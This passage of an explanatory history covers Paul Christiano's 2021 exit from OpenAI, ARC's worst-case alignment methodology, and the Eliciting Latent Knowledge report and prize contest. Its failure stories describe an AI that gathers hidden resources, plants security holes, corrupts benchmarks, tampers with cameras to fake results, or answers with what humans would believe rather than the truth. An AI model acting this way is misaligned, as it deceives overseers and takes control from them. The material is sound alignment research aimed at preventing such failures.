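Christiano wrote that the departures had also led to a lot of "safety-relevant shakeups" at OpenAI, and that this felt to him like an unusually good time to change his team's management.

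He didn't explain why, but the changes already under way at OpenAI suggest a possible reason. The company had just put Murati in charge of bringing research, products and safety closer together. Two people who had overseen safety work had left: Dario Amodei, who had led the safety team before his promotion, and his sister Daniela, who had been vice president of safety and policy. A new manager could help shape the new arrangements from the start, which would be less disruptive than changing managers after they had settled.

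There is an equally good argument that it was a bad time to leave, because a team that has just lost its most senior supporters may badly need a manager whom people in the company know and trust. Christiano seems to have recognized this. He wrote that it wasn't very clear whether the upheaval made it a good or a bad time for a change, and that his feeling that it was a good time "might have been a rationalization, hard to say".

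This admission makes the state of the team a weak explanation for the timing, since Christiano himself wasn't sure it had influenced him. It also makes the rest of his answer more believable, because he raised, unprompted, the possibility that he was fooling himself. Someone trying to make his exit look neat would have left out both that and the remark about coincidence.

If Christiano was right about his own motives, the split affected when he left more than whether he would leave. But "eventually" is vague. For years he had expected to return to theory without doing so, and he had already put it off once when Irving left. If Amodei and the others had stayed, Christiano might have stayed for several more years too.

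### Applied alignment and the handover to Jan Leike

The participant also asked whether people should still apply to OpenAI, and Christiano spent about half of his answer on this. He wrote that strong applied teams gain practice and also "social capital", which in a company means that colleagues listen to them. He called such teams an unusually unambiguous good.

He was just as positive elsewhere in the session, when someone asked which safety research had actually reduced the risk from AI. Christiano answered by imagining that a great deal of computing power suddenly arrived, and that the companies training the largest models could reach dangerous levels of ability at once. The techniques they would then use are the ones that have helped. The first he mentioned was reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the best evaluations available, and he thought it would directly help that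 people inside the companies were already used to it. He expected debate and iterated amplification to make a moderate difference by improving how people used AI systems to help with those evaluations. He also thought that who was on the alignment teams and how the companies were governed would matter a lot, though those are harder to trace back to safety research.

After leaving, Christiano was still tentatively enthusiastic about OpenAI's applied alignment work and thought the company was a good place to do it. He warned that he knew less about OpenAI than he had a few months earlier, and that readers might do better to listen to people who worked there. He also mentioned DeepMind and Google as reasonable choices, and ARC for people who were a good fit.

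His recommendation covers only one kind of research. He gave no opinion on Altman's leadership, the deal with Microsoft or OpenAI's overall effect on the world. Somebody with serious doubts about all three could still have thought it was good for OpenAI to have an alignment team, and sent people to join it for that reason.

By the end of April, Jan Leike was running the team that Christiano was recommending, and Christiano reported that there were now some similar efforts elsewhere in the company. Leike had joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He was a natural successor because he had worked with Christiano on the 2017 paper on human preferences and had continued at DeepMind with human feedback and recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human feedback help people judge the work of more capable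 models. Christiano's team had been doing something similar when it used weaker models to help people oversee the summaries of stronger ones.

Leike's exit three years later was very different. In 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of a new team, Superalignment, which aimed to work out by mid-2027 how to align AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and, according to Fortune (2024), wrote publicly that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He added that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

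Christiano had led the same team and made no such complaint when he left. But Leike arrived around the time Christiano left, so he could not have known firsthand what Christiano's last year there was like. Leike's criticism is evidence about later conditions at OpenAI, and only weak evidence about 2020.

### Comparison with the Anthropic exits

The two exits were close in time and involved people who had worked together for years, but otherwise had little in common.

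| | Christiano | Anthropic's founders |
|---|---|---|
| When they left | End of January 2021 | December 2020, with recruits following until February |
| Alone or together | Alone | Seven people resigned together |
| Where they went | ARC, a nonprofit with one researcher at first | Anthropic, a company that launched with $124 million |
| Training large models | Not part of the starting plan | Central to the plan |
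| Reasons they gave at the time | A wish to do theory; colleagues had left; it seemed a good moment to change the team's management | A new project, with probably less focus on products and more on research |
| What they said about OpenAI | Still a good place for applied alignment work | Amodei was proud of the shared work and expected OpenAI to do "really great things" |

The founders of Anthropic had planned in secret and hired lawyers, while Christiano took three months to announce an organisation and spent part of that time off work. In the question session, he guessed that he would hire perhaps two researchers in 2021. Tech Brew calculated that Anthropic's first funding round was about six and a half times the size of an average Series A, which is typically a start-up's first large investment round.

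By a later count, none of the seven members of the Reflection team went to Anthropic. Anthropic drew its people from other parts of OpenAI, including the engineers behind GPT-3 and the groups working on interpretability, scaling laws and policy. Most of Christiano's team stayed at OpenAI when he left.

All this makes it unlikely that Christiano was simply a late member of the Anthropic group. He may still have had his own disagreements with OpenAI, though he stated no grievance in the spring of 2021.

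Amodei's farewell in OpenAI's December 2020 announcement was warm despite years of mistrust, so friendly parting words are weak evidence of good relations. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could also forbid departing staff from criticising the company, so a former employee's silence is weak evidence too.

An agreement not to criticise OpenAI might have stopped Christiano from complaining, but it wouldn't have required him to recommend the company to job applicants, as he did. His next step was also consistent with the reasons he gave for leaving. He said that he wanted to do theory, and at the organisation he founded, at first he did only that.

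Some of what he wrote can still be read in different ways. His unlisted reasons for thinking OpenAI wasn't the best place for theory could include complaints about how it was run, or they could all be minor, such as too many meetings. He also didn't say what the safety-related shakeups were or whether he approved of them.

A participant also asked Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. He listed five possibilities in rough order of plausibility. The first two were that he would crowd out people who could have done better work, and that he would persuade others of conclusions that turned out to be wrong. The third was that he would give "social cover" to irresponsible projects that wanted to appear to be contributing to alignment. The fifth was that alignment techniques would bring dangerous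 AI closer, either because developers need them to build powerful systems at all or because they make such systems more profitable.

Christiano didn't mention OpenAI or any other company, and he didn't present these last two as things that had happened, though a critic of OpenAI might have raised either against working there. He thought that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that might make it safe, so he felt "pretty comfortable" about the balance of harms and benefits. He had clearly thought about how alignment research can do harm, but nothing in the answer suggests that this led him to leave.

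### How observers read the exit

In the online thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a commenter who had grown more worried about OpenAI's effect on AI risk said the biggest uncertainty in that judgment was the future of Christiano and his team. Another commenter later reported that Christiano had announced his departure the day before. That prompted the question of what alignment research was left at OpenAI and whether any of it would affect the company's work on AGI. Someone then pointed out that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

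Some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, treated all the departures as one event. In *Links For May* (2021), Alexander wrote that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had "left en masse for poorly-understood reasons", listing Christiano with Dario Amodei, Olah and Clark. In the same paragraph, he linked to the session in which Christiano had given his reasons about three weeks earlier. He also disclosed that he knew Christiano and thought well of him.

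Alexander was right that little was known about the others. He published his post eight days before Anthropic introduced itself, and could say only that Amodei was working with a nonprofit called the Cooperative AI Foundation. But the phrase was already out of date for Christiano, and it spread. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, quoted it as evidence that OpenAI might no longer be good for the world. The same writer dated the "mass exodus" to May, the month of Alexander's post, although everyone on the list had been gone since the winter.

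A more careful sceptic, who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors at the end of 2021, also put all the exits in December 2020 but did separate Christiano's destination from Anthropic. The reviewer wrote that the exits were "ostensibly" unrelated to each other and to any problems at OpenAI, but that the stated motives didn't fully make sense. The reviewer asked why people who wanted to do safety work couldn't do it at OpenAI, and thought the company seemed not to have lined up replacements, although it now had Leike. Even so, the review described OpenAI as a potentially excellent place to apply for a job.

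Christiano left partly because most of his safety work at OpenAI was not the kind he wanted to do. Less than a fifth of his team's effort went into theory, and he also had to manage the team. Once Leike arrived, Christiano could have handed over the team and stayed as a researcher with nobody to manage. He preferred to leave, and one reason he gave was that staying had become less useful to him after so many of the people he talked with had gone. He also had reasons, which he did not list, for thinking OpenAI a poor place for theory, and these may have contributed.

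## The premise on which ARC was founded in 2021

When Christiano announced ARC in April 2021, he was its only researcher. He described it as a nonprofit focused on intent alignment, and included a short form for anyone who might want to join later. He thought there was a good chance that his theoretical work would greatly improve alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading AI laboratories would adopt the improvements.

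Christiano wanted to start with a small team doing theory. Over the medium term, and perhaps quite soon, he also expected to test the resulting methods, help laboratories adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy. In the question session a few days later, he said ARC would double in size every year or two for a while if things went fairly well. He also said that after doing more theory on his own, he might find it less promising and make his first hires in another area.

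When a participant asked how ARC's work was supposed to lead to a better future, Christiano said he was looking for ideas, ideally a complete algorithm, that would work well in practice. Laboratories could adopt them right away and would be much better prepared for later alignment problems. ARC would publish the ideas and help laboratories use them. If laboratories were slow to do so, the alignment community would at least have a proposal it believed in and could campaign for. He also hoped that ARC's advice might one day count as best practice, so that even a company that mainly wanted to look responsible would follow it.

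The plan depends on finding a good method. In *My research methodology*, an essay from the same spring, Christiano explained why he thought he could find one largely by thinking. He thanked Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, among others, for comments on the draft.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano most wanted to avoid an AI that strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct it. He called such an AI egregiously misaligned. He wrote that most techniques for preventing this depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they behave in new situations and how they change as they grow. But he thought it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment whatever those facts turn out to be.

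Christiano therefore set himself a worst-case standard. He would look for a way of training AI for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. The method also had to be competitive, meaning that developers could use it and still keep up with their rivals. Without that condition the problem would be easy, since developers could avoid misalignment by not building AI at all.

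The standard is meant to hold however far developers scale up machine learning. On its website, the Alignment Research Center says it expects modern techniques to produce severe misalignment if people apply them with large enough computers and datasets. Developers may adapt before the consequences are catastrophic, but the risk would be lower if they had already adopted methods that work at any scale.

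This differs from what most engineers ask of a method. Christiano said that Geoffrey Irving, who led the Reflection team before him, had probably never worried as much as he did about the theoretical limits of amplification. He attributed this partly to Irving's more typical goal of finding something good enough to work in practice.

Christiano acknowledged that his standard might be impossible to meet, but he thought it could make research faster. Researchers have to build and run a method to see how it behaves in practice, which can take a lot of computing and labelling, as it did for OpenAI's summarisation models. Under the worst-case standard, one person can reject a method by thinking of a single way it could go wrong, which may take an afternoon. Researchers can also use simple or extreme hypothetical cases, because a method meant to work everywhere has to work in those too. A method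 that survives has a good chance of suiting future AI systems, even if nobody can predict what they will look like.

One reader accepted only the last of these advantages. The reader argued that you would need to understand how the method behaves in general to know that no failure story exists, and that solutions that work in made-up cases often fail in real ones. Christiano replied that the speed helps at the beginning, because you can go through ideas quickly until one works in all the made-up cases and is hard to find fault with. He thought the field was a long way from that point. He guessed that an algorithm that got there would have the right basic shape, though how close it would be to working in practice was an open question.

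He had another reason to think that work with paper and pencil would make a lot of progress. In the question session he said that the alignment problem for neural networks seemed to him extremely similar to the one for random program search, in which a computer tries out programs until one does well on a task. In both cases you get something that performs well, but you don't know how it does so. If the difficulty doesn't depend on the details of neural networks, learning more of those details may not remove it.

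ARC acknowledges on its website that, by ruling out ideas on paper, its researchers may completely miss strategies that would work because realistic models have some structure that made-up ones lack.

### Proposing methods and finding their flaws

In practice, Christiano alternated between thinking of an alignment method and thinking of a story about how it fails. One reader pointed out that researchers in programming languages use a similar procedure to write programs automatically. They want to establish a statement of the form

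there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y) holds.

Here x is an alignment method, y is a plausible way the world could be, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. You start with any x and look for a y in which it fails. You add that y to a list, find a new x that is safe in every case on the list, and look for another failure. In some programming problems, a computer can end the search by showing that no further failure exists. Christiano's search has no such check, and ends when people can't think of another plausible case in which the method fails.

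His essay has three examples, each a response to the failure of the one before.

The first is close to the work he had done at OpenAI. An AI system with cameras and motors learns to predict what the cameras will show after any given series of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a reward model learns from the ratings. The system searches for a plan whose predicted video the reward model would rate highly.

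Now suppose the system comes to understand the world better than the people watching the videos. Some plans would gain it influence in ways that people can't see or wouldn't understand. It could use that influence to hack the cameras and show a convincing fiction, which can look much better than any future the system could really bring about. The search for a high rating would therefore lead to a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to fake the video.

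To check whether such a story makes sense, Christiano adds details. Perhaps people have asked the system to design a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole too subtle for them to notice, and sends an innocent-looking email that asks an outside attacker for help. It then corrupts the benchmarks people use to measure the cluster's performance. Christiano would have dropped the story if its details had contradicted each other or known facts about the world.

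The robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object in 2017 was a small example of this failure, but people could see what was wrong there, whereas in Christiano's story they can't. He thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time to appear. A company deciding what to sell next year might reasonably accept that risk, but under the worst-case standard, the story was enough reason for him to look for another method.

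An obvious response is to give people AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Iterated amplification and debate both do this, as does recursive reward modelling, which Leike had worked on. Christiano's second failure story is about all methods of this kind.

In it, an AI system learns a good model of the physical world from a huge number of videos. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model little by little to reduce its errors. The model can predict what the cameras will show and also events they don't show, such as what code is running on somebody's computer. Those predictions are irreplaceable and worth a lot of money.

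In amplification, people and assistants would check the model by breaking the work of finding it into small pieces. But gradient descent did far more computation to find the model than the finished system can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous and complicated for the system to have memorised. The assistants therefore can't go back over the work, and people have no way to find out what the model represents about events off screen.

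Christiano had written about this problem in 2020, when he called such knowledge inaccessible information. You can check a prediction of what your bank statement will show, but a prediction of how much money you really have is harder to check, because someone may have tampered with the statement. He compared an organisation that relies only on what it can check to a company that makes every decision by testing the effect on a few easily measured numbers. That company would use up whatever it wasn't measuring, such as its customers' goodwill, and its software would become impossible to maintain.

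This leaves developers with two bad options. If they don't trust the model and refuse to use it, they fall behind competitors who use theirs. If they use it, they face the same problem as in the first story, because the AI may find a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view end up hacking the cameras.

A third method, imitative generalisation, is meant to avoid this by changing the kind of model the AI searches for. Beth Barnes, who had run the human debates at OpenAI, explained the idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Developers can train a model on questions people can answer and hope it will answer harder ones correctly. But it may instead learn to answer as a person would, even when it has the information to give a better answer. Barnes presented imitative generalisation as a possible way to narrow the gap between the information a model has and the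 information people can train it to give them.

Under this method, the AI searches for a description of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. The person has to find the description believable and be able to use it to predict the data. If D is the data and z is the description, one can write the goal as finding the z that maximises

log P(z) + log P(D | z).

The first term measures how likely the person considers the description before seeing any data. The second measures how well the person predicts the data using the description. If the search succeeds, people can make the same predictions as the AI and can also work out from the description whether someone is hacking the camera.

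Christiano needed what he called an exotic situation to break this method. In that situation, the best description of the world is entirely about atoms and includes a recipe for reading the next frame of video from their positions. It predicts D as well as any description could. Adding a passage that explains which arrangements of atoms amount to a hacked camera wouldn't improve the predictions, so the second term would stay the same. But a description that makes more claims is less likely to be entirely right, so the first term would go down. The search would therefore leave out the passage about hacking, even though people need it most.

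Christiano found that this story contradicted itself, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, and no computer can simulate every atom of a world that includes itself. Imitative generalisation briefly seemed safe, but the same problem could arise without the AI modelling atoms. The AI could use any concepts that are simpler than human ones or merely unfamiliar to humans. He concluded that something like this probably could happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

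One reader asked why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict the things they cared about and tell the AI to search again. They might well notice, but a second search would help only if they could tell a correct account of those things from one that was only convincing. Amplification had the same difficulty. Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) used the tampered camera as the central example of ARC's first major research problem.

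### What Christiano would count as success

If the search goes well, it produces an algorithm that is precise enough to program and for which nobody can tell a story about how it would fail. The next step is to build it and see how it works.

Christiano thought he would more likely reach a point where every method he knew looked doomed. He could then go back to the failure stories, look for a hidden contradiction, and perhaps add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. One assumption he was willing to consider was "strategy stealing", the idea that people can use AI to compete for influence as effectively as a misaligned AI could compete for itself.

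If that didn't help either, he would try to combine the failure stories into one general account of why alignment might be impossible. He counted this as a second kind of success, because it would show where the fundamental difficulty lies and what would have to be true of the world for any method to work.

A reader named Ofer suggested an argument of this kind against every method that relies on AI helpers. Any model capable enough to help with alignment may also be capable enough to be dangerously misaligned without anyone noticing in time. Ofer compared this to evolution. The first mammal was too simple to be a threat or to help with such work. Humans may be useful, but they are not simple enough to be safe, and no species on the path between them seems to have been both useful and safe. As Ofer acknowledged, evolution wasn't trying to produce such a species, so the comparison doesn't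 show that engineers couldn't build a model that is both.

Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment method that looks like it works at 25 to 50 percent. He meant a method for which he and others couldn't think of a plausible failure story, though one might still exist. At those odds, he was "very excited to gamble on it". In the question session, he put the chance at about even and called this his biggest disagreement with the people around him. He said they didn't expect such an algorithm but were glad he was going to try.

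He also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter. He therefore founded ARC on a premise he thought could easily be wrong. In August 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation had about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, though by then it had a more specific plan.

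In 2021 Christiano also expected powerful AI to be decades away. His median date for AI that makes the world economy double every four years was 2065, with perhaps a 25 percent chance by 2040, though he told participants not to hold him to these numbers. A few years spent on theory would therefore use a smaller share of the time he expected to have than if he had expected such AI by 2030.

When people told Christiano that 50 percent was far too optimistic, he admitted that the number came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had seemed almost hopeless to him ten years earlier, and he had made steady progress since then, although much of it was rediscovering what others already knew. He had also noticed that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science can surprisingly often either solve a problem or work out why they can't, and he thought worst-case alignment was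 more like those problems than like the messy practical problem of alignment. Modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, and he saw no reason why alignment couldn't rely on such algorithms too.

These are reasons to try, but they don't support a particular number, and Christiano named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about the whole approach. In the question session he said his most important research mistake was dismissing learning by imitation, and more or less all machine learning approaches to alignment, between 2012 and 2014. He recognised the mistake only when he tried to write down carefully why those approaches were doomed. That is a good argument for spelling out failure stories in detail, as he now did, but it is also some reason for caution when he rules out ideas on paper.

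### The role of experiments

Many machine learning researchers would object that nobody can work out a reliable alignment method without running it, and Christiano agreed. The best he expected from theory was some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments could still turn up a failure that nobody had imagined.

Researchers would also need experiments to measure the cost of alignment. A theoretical argument might establish that training an aligned model costs only a limited amount more than training an ordinary one, but developers need to know whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much, and how that changes as models grow. Then they would have to write the code, fix the bugs and collect the data. Christiano expected applied work to eventually take orders of magnitude more investment than theory, even if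 the theorists found a really good algorithm.

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, asked what Christiano would do before letting a system built this way become superintelligent. Christiano said he would want a lot of testing, including attacks on the system with inputs chosen to make it misbehave. He would also want people to change the training in whatever ways seemed worst, as long as the safety arguments still applied, and then evaluate the result thoroughly.

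Christiano wanted other people to do applied work while he did theory, partly because they might discover facts that make alignment easier. He put even odds on theory having nothing big to offer, so he thought the field shouldn't wait for it.

Researchers at Anthropic took a much less favourable view of theory in a 2025 post. They argued that techniques such as RLHF can probably align early AGI systems adequately without a deep breakthrough, at least under ideal circumstances. They also thought that theorists were unlikely, in the short term, to understand the risk of misalignment well enough to make reliable predictions. Their claim is about the first AGI systems, while Christiano wanted a method that works at any scale, so both could be right. But if existing techniques can safely produce AI systems that are good at alignment research, those systems might find the general method, leaving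 less reason to look for it in advance.

### Unrealistic models and vague stories

Other critics doubted that Christiano's examples were realistic. The neural networks in them simulate atoms or draw logical conclusions from a list of axioms, and these critics thought real networks don't learn anything so tidy.

Christiano agreed that real networks would be messier, but he expected powerful ones to do things similar to logical deduction, or to modelling physics at some level of detail. He doubted that a method that failed on such simple thinking would work on complicated thinking. He had never seen an alignment method that worked because a model was complicated. A big, messy model is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist only of such parts. If a method worked for simple models but failed for complicated ones, he could start with the simple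 case and then move on to the complicated one.

This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the made-up cases are too hard. It is a weaker reply to the possibility, mentioned on ARC's website, that realistic models have helpful structure a method could use. Christiano hadn't seen a method that depended on messiness, but people who reject ideas on paper, using simplified models, aren't well placed to find one.

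Another difficulty is that Christiano never defined "plausible". When a theorist in computer science shows that an algorithm runs slowly in the worst case, that case may be a particular graph, a set of points and the links between them, which anyone can write down and check, but nobody can completely write down a story about the world. Christiano called this a real difference and expected it to make traditional theorists harder to persuade. But he argued that, in practice, theorists also begin with a vague hard case, rarely write out the whole graph, and learn which vague cases to trust by making many of them precise.

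Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, liked the general approach but didn't think he could carry it out himself. His basic worry was that people can't fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. That objection applies to every proposal, so treating it as decisive would rule them all out.

Christiano answered that a failure story has to end with something bad happening and explain how it happened. If the model decides to kill people, the story should describe what kind of model it is, why training produced it and what it was thinking. He would keep asking for details until he found a contradiction or felt convinced that the rest could be filled in. Shah replied with a general recipe in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance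 arises. Christiano said he basically starts there, then asks what about the rule and the circumstance gets people killed. He agreed that deciding when to stop asking takes judgment. Shah said they didn't really disagree, but that he couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgment.

If an experienced researcher who is sympathetic to the method can't tell which stories count, two people could apply the standard honestly and reject different methods. This was less of a problem while Christiano worked alone, but he wanted to hire a team and eventually to persuade whole companies.

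Christiano thought vague standards can become precise over time, and gave cryptography as an example. Its early theorists asked for stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually came to define security exactly.

Dai drew the opposite lesson from cryptography and asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Cryptographers have precise definitions and mathematical proofs, but attackers have broken systems that were proven secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that didn't match the real systems.

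Christiano wasn't sure how to answer. His impression was that theorists can usually describe such attacks beforehand, and that the people who build the systems don't care enough to prevent them. He proposed testing this on SSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. He guessed that people already knew of important weaknesses in its security proof, and that if they didn't, an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. If he was right, cryptographic systems fail more because people ignore possible attacks than because they can't imagine them, and a field that took every story seriously might do better. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he studied actual cases of experts making subtle and surprising mistakes. He also doubted that the two problems were alike, because cryptographers have to defend against an enemy who already exists, while alignment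 researchers are mostly trying not to create one.

### Whether misalignment is the default

The sharpest exchange was about a sentence that Christiano later changed. In the first version of the essay, he called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be.

A commenter found this bizarre, because both of them agreed that a system which optimises hard for almost any goal will turn against people by default. Such a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The commenter worried that a newcomer would conclude from the sentence that developers have to do something unusual to get a dangerous AI, when nobody could yet write down a training method that reliably avoids one.

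Christiano replaced the sentence with something milder, but stood by what he had meant. He compared the situation to opening a compressed file and finding that it has made your computer record everything you type and send it to a stranger. Careless programmers make this possible all the time, so in a sense it is the default. But it is still an extreme thing for a file to do, and good programmers should be able to prevent it without first answering every question about how compression works. He also didn't accept that most serious attempts to build useful AI will lead to disaster just because most goals do.

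Another reader made a similar point about bridges. Most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, yet you could safely bet that the next real bridge will stay up. The reply was that this bet is safe because engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

Christiano said that most of his disagreement with the commenter about the chances of survival had little to do with theory. He thought it much more likely that developers could get by with improvised methods until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. A smaller part of his optimism came from his hopes for new alignment methods, which he guessed might remove 25 to 50 percent of the total risk.

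In ARC's research, Christiano relied more heavily on his intuition about avoidable mistakes. If he wrote a program and it began searching for clever ways to kill him, he felt that he must have made a mistake he could have avoided, regardless of the facts about neural networks. He said that losing this intuition would in some sense change his conclusion. If someone asked him for a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, he would wonder why that should be possible at all.

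## The first test of the premise: Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2021 to 2023

On 14 December 2021, eight months after announcing ARC, Christiano published the organization's first technical report, written with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. It addresses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. The report gave outsiders their first detailed view of how far ARC could get by proposing algorithms and describing scenarios in which they fail.

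Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

### The vault and the two reporters

The main example is a vault that holds a diamond. It has a camera and too many moving parts for stopping thieves for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. As in the first failure story in Christiano's methodology essay, the system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

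In some of the videos people like, the diamond appears to be there but is gone. Someone may have replaced it with a fake, or the chosen actions may have included tampering with the camera. The owner sees only the screen and can't tell. But the predictor must have taken the swap or the tampering into account to work out what the camera would show. In this sense, it "knows" that the diamond isn't there.

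Adding cameras would make tampering harder, but ARC didn't want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways around the cameras. It wanted to add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could then reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

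The simplest way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, a weak AI could run the vault for a while and tamper with the camera only in obvious ways. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also do so for the hard ones.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for ways this could fail by supposing that the predictor and the human both think with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. If you know the values of some variables, you can calculate how likely different values of the others are, which is called inference. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

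Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's variables and converts them into human terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and says where it is.
- The human simulator uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator's answer is a function T(s) of the predictor's internal state s, and the human simulator's is a function H(v, a) of the video v and the actions a. In the training examples people know what happened, so T(s) = H(v, a) every time and the two reporters get the same score. They disagree only when a plan fools people, in which case the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people get even one training label wrong, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistake.

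A predictor could plausibly do some of its reasoning with something like a Bayes net, and under the worst-case standard that possibility was enough to reject the training method.

### Better labels

The owner could get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching the video. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will get this example wrong, so training will discourage that imitation.

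The counterexample is a more thorough human simulator, which checks for all 100 flaws. It agrees with the operator whenever the direct translator does, but it misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors first, but Christiano had already objected to amplification on the grounds that people can't realistically retrace everything a model has learned, and the same objection applies here. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could cost much more to train than one that only predicts the shape.

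### Three penalties and how they fail

Since labels alone didn't seem able to separate the two reporters, the authors looked for a penalty based on how a reporter works. Training would then look for the reporter r that minimises

L(r) + C(r),

where L(r) is its error on the labelled questions and C(r) is the penalty. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same L, so training prefers whichever has the lower C. ARC needed a penalty that is lower for the direct translator in every plausible case.

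Penalising complexity may stop favouring the direct translator over the human simulator as the predictor grows. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The human model stays the same size however large the predictor grows, but the dictionary may not. If successive predictors represent the world as rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, each step makes it more complicated to specify which arrangements of variables amount to a diamond in a room. At some point the dictionary is longer than the human model, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

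"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats a penalty on computation time as more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to do inference in the human's net, while the direct translator can look up a result the predictor has already calculated. In a net with 10 trillion variables, the lookup could still be slow, because the answer may depend on a large share of them. The penalty would then favor the direct translator only if the human simulator faced hard inference problems. Decoding an encrypted message is one such problem, but it would probably defeat the direct translator too. A clever set of training questions might still be hard for the human simulator alone, so the paper leaves this idea open.

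The third penalty would grow with each further calculation by the predictor that a reporter waits for before answering. A human simulator has to wait for the final video, which the predictor calculates last, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated where the diamond is.

The counterexample here is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen, but already certain that no human will believe it did. The fastest reporter stops as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe, so here it stops early and answers that the diamond is safe.

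None of the proposals solved the problem, but the researchers were encouraged. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any penalty that favours the direct translator, and several of their ideas now did so in the simplest cases. They were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also explains what a solution would be for, using a deliberately silly example. In it, the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to score it on the cakes it bakes, and the AI eventually seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 out of 10. ARC hoped to extract the knowledge such an AI would have gained, without training the AI itself, and let people use that knowledge for better purposes. Some of the knowledge might be in a form no person can read, and ELK is the step that would make it readable. ARC believed this step was much of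 the difficulty of the whole plan. Even if every step worked, the resulting AI might behave well in training and dangerously afterwards.

### The prize contest of early 2022

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC then offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for better ideas, with a deadline of 15 February 2022. Entrants could win without solving ELK if they described a training method that handled every counterexample on ARC's list, so that ARC would have to come up with a new one. ARC warned that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough, and that the penalty would probably have to depend on what happens inside the model.

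In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he couldn't accept a prize because he was on ARC's board. Karnofsky later estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He said he had achieved his goal of understanding the report well enough to nitpick it, but hadn't found a solution he would be excited about.

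ARC received 197 proposals. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 ARC had reserved for an idea it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

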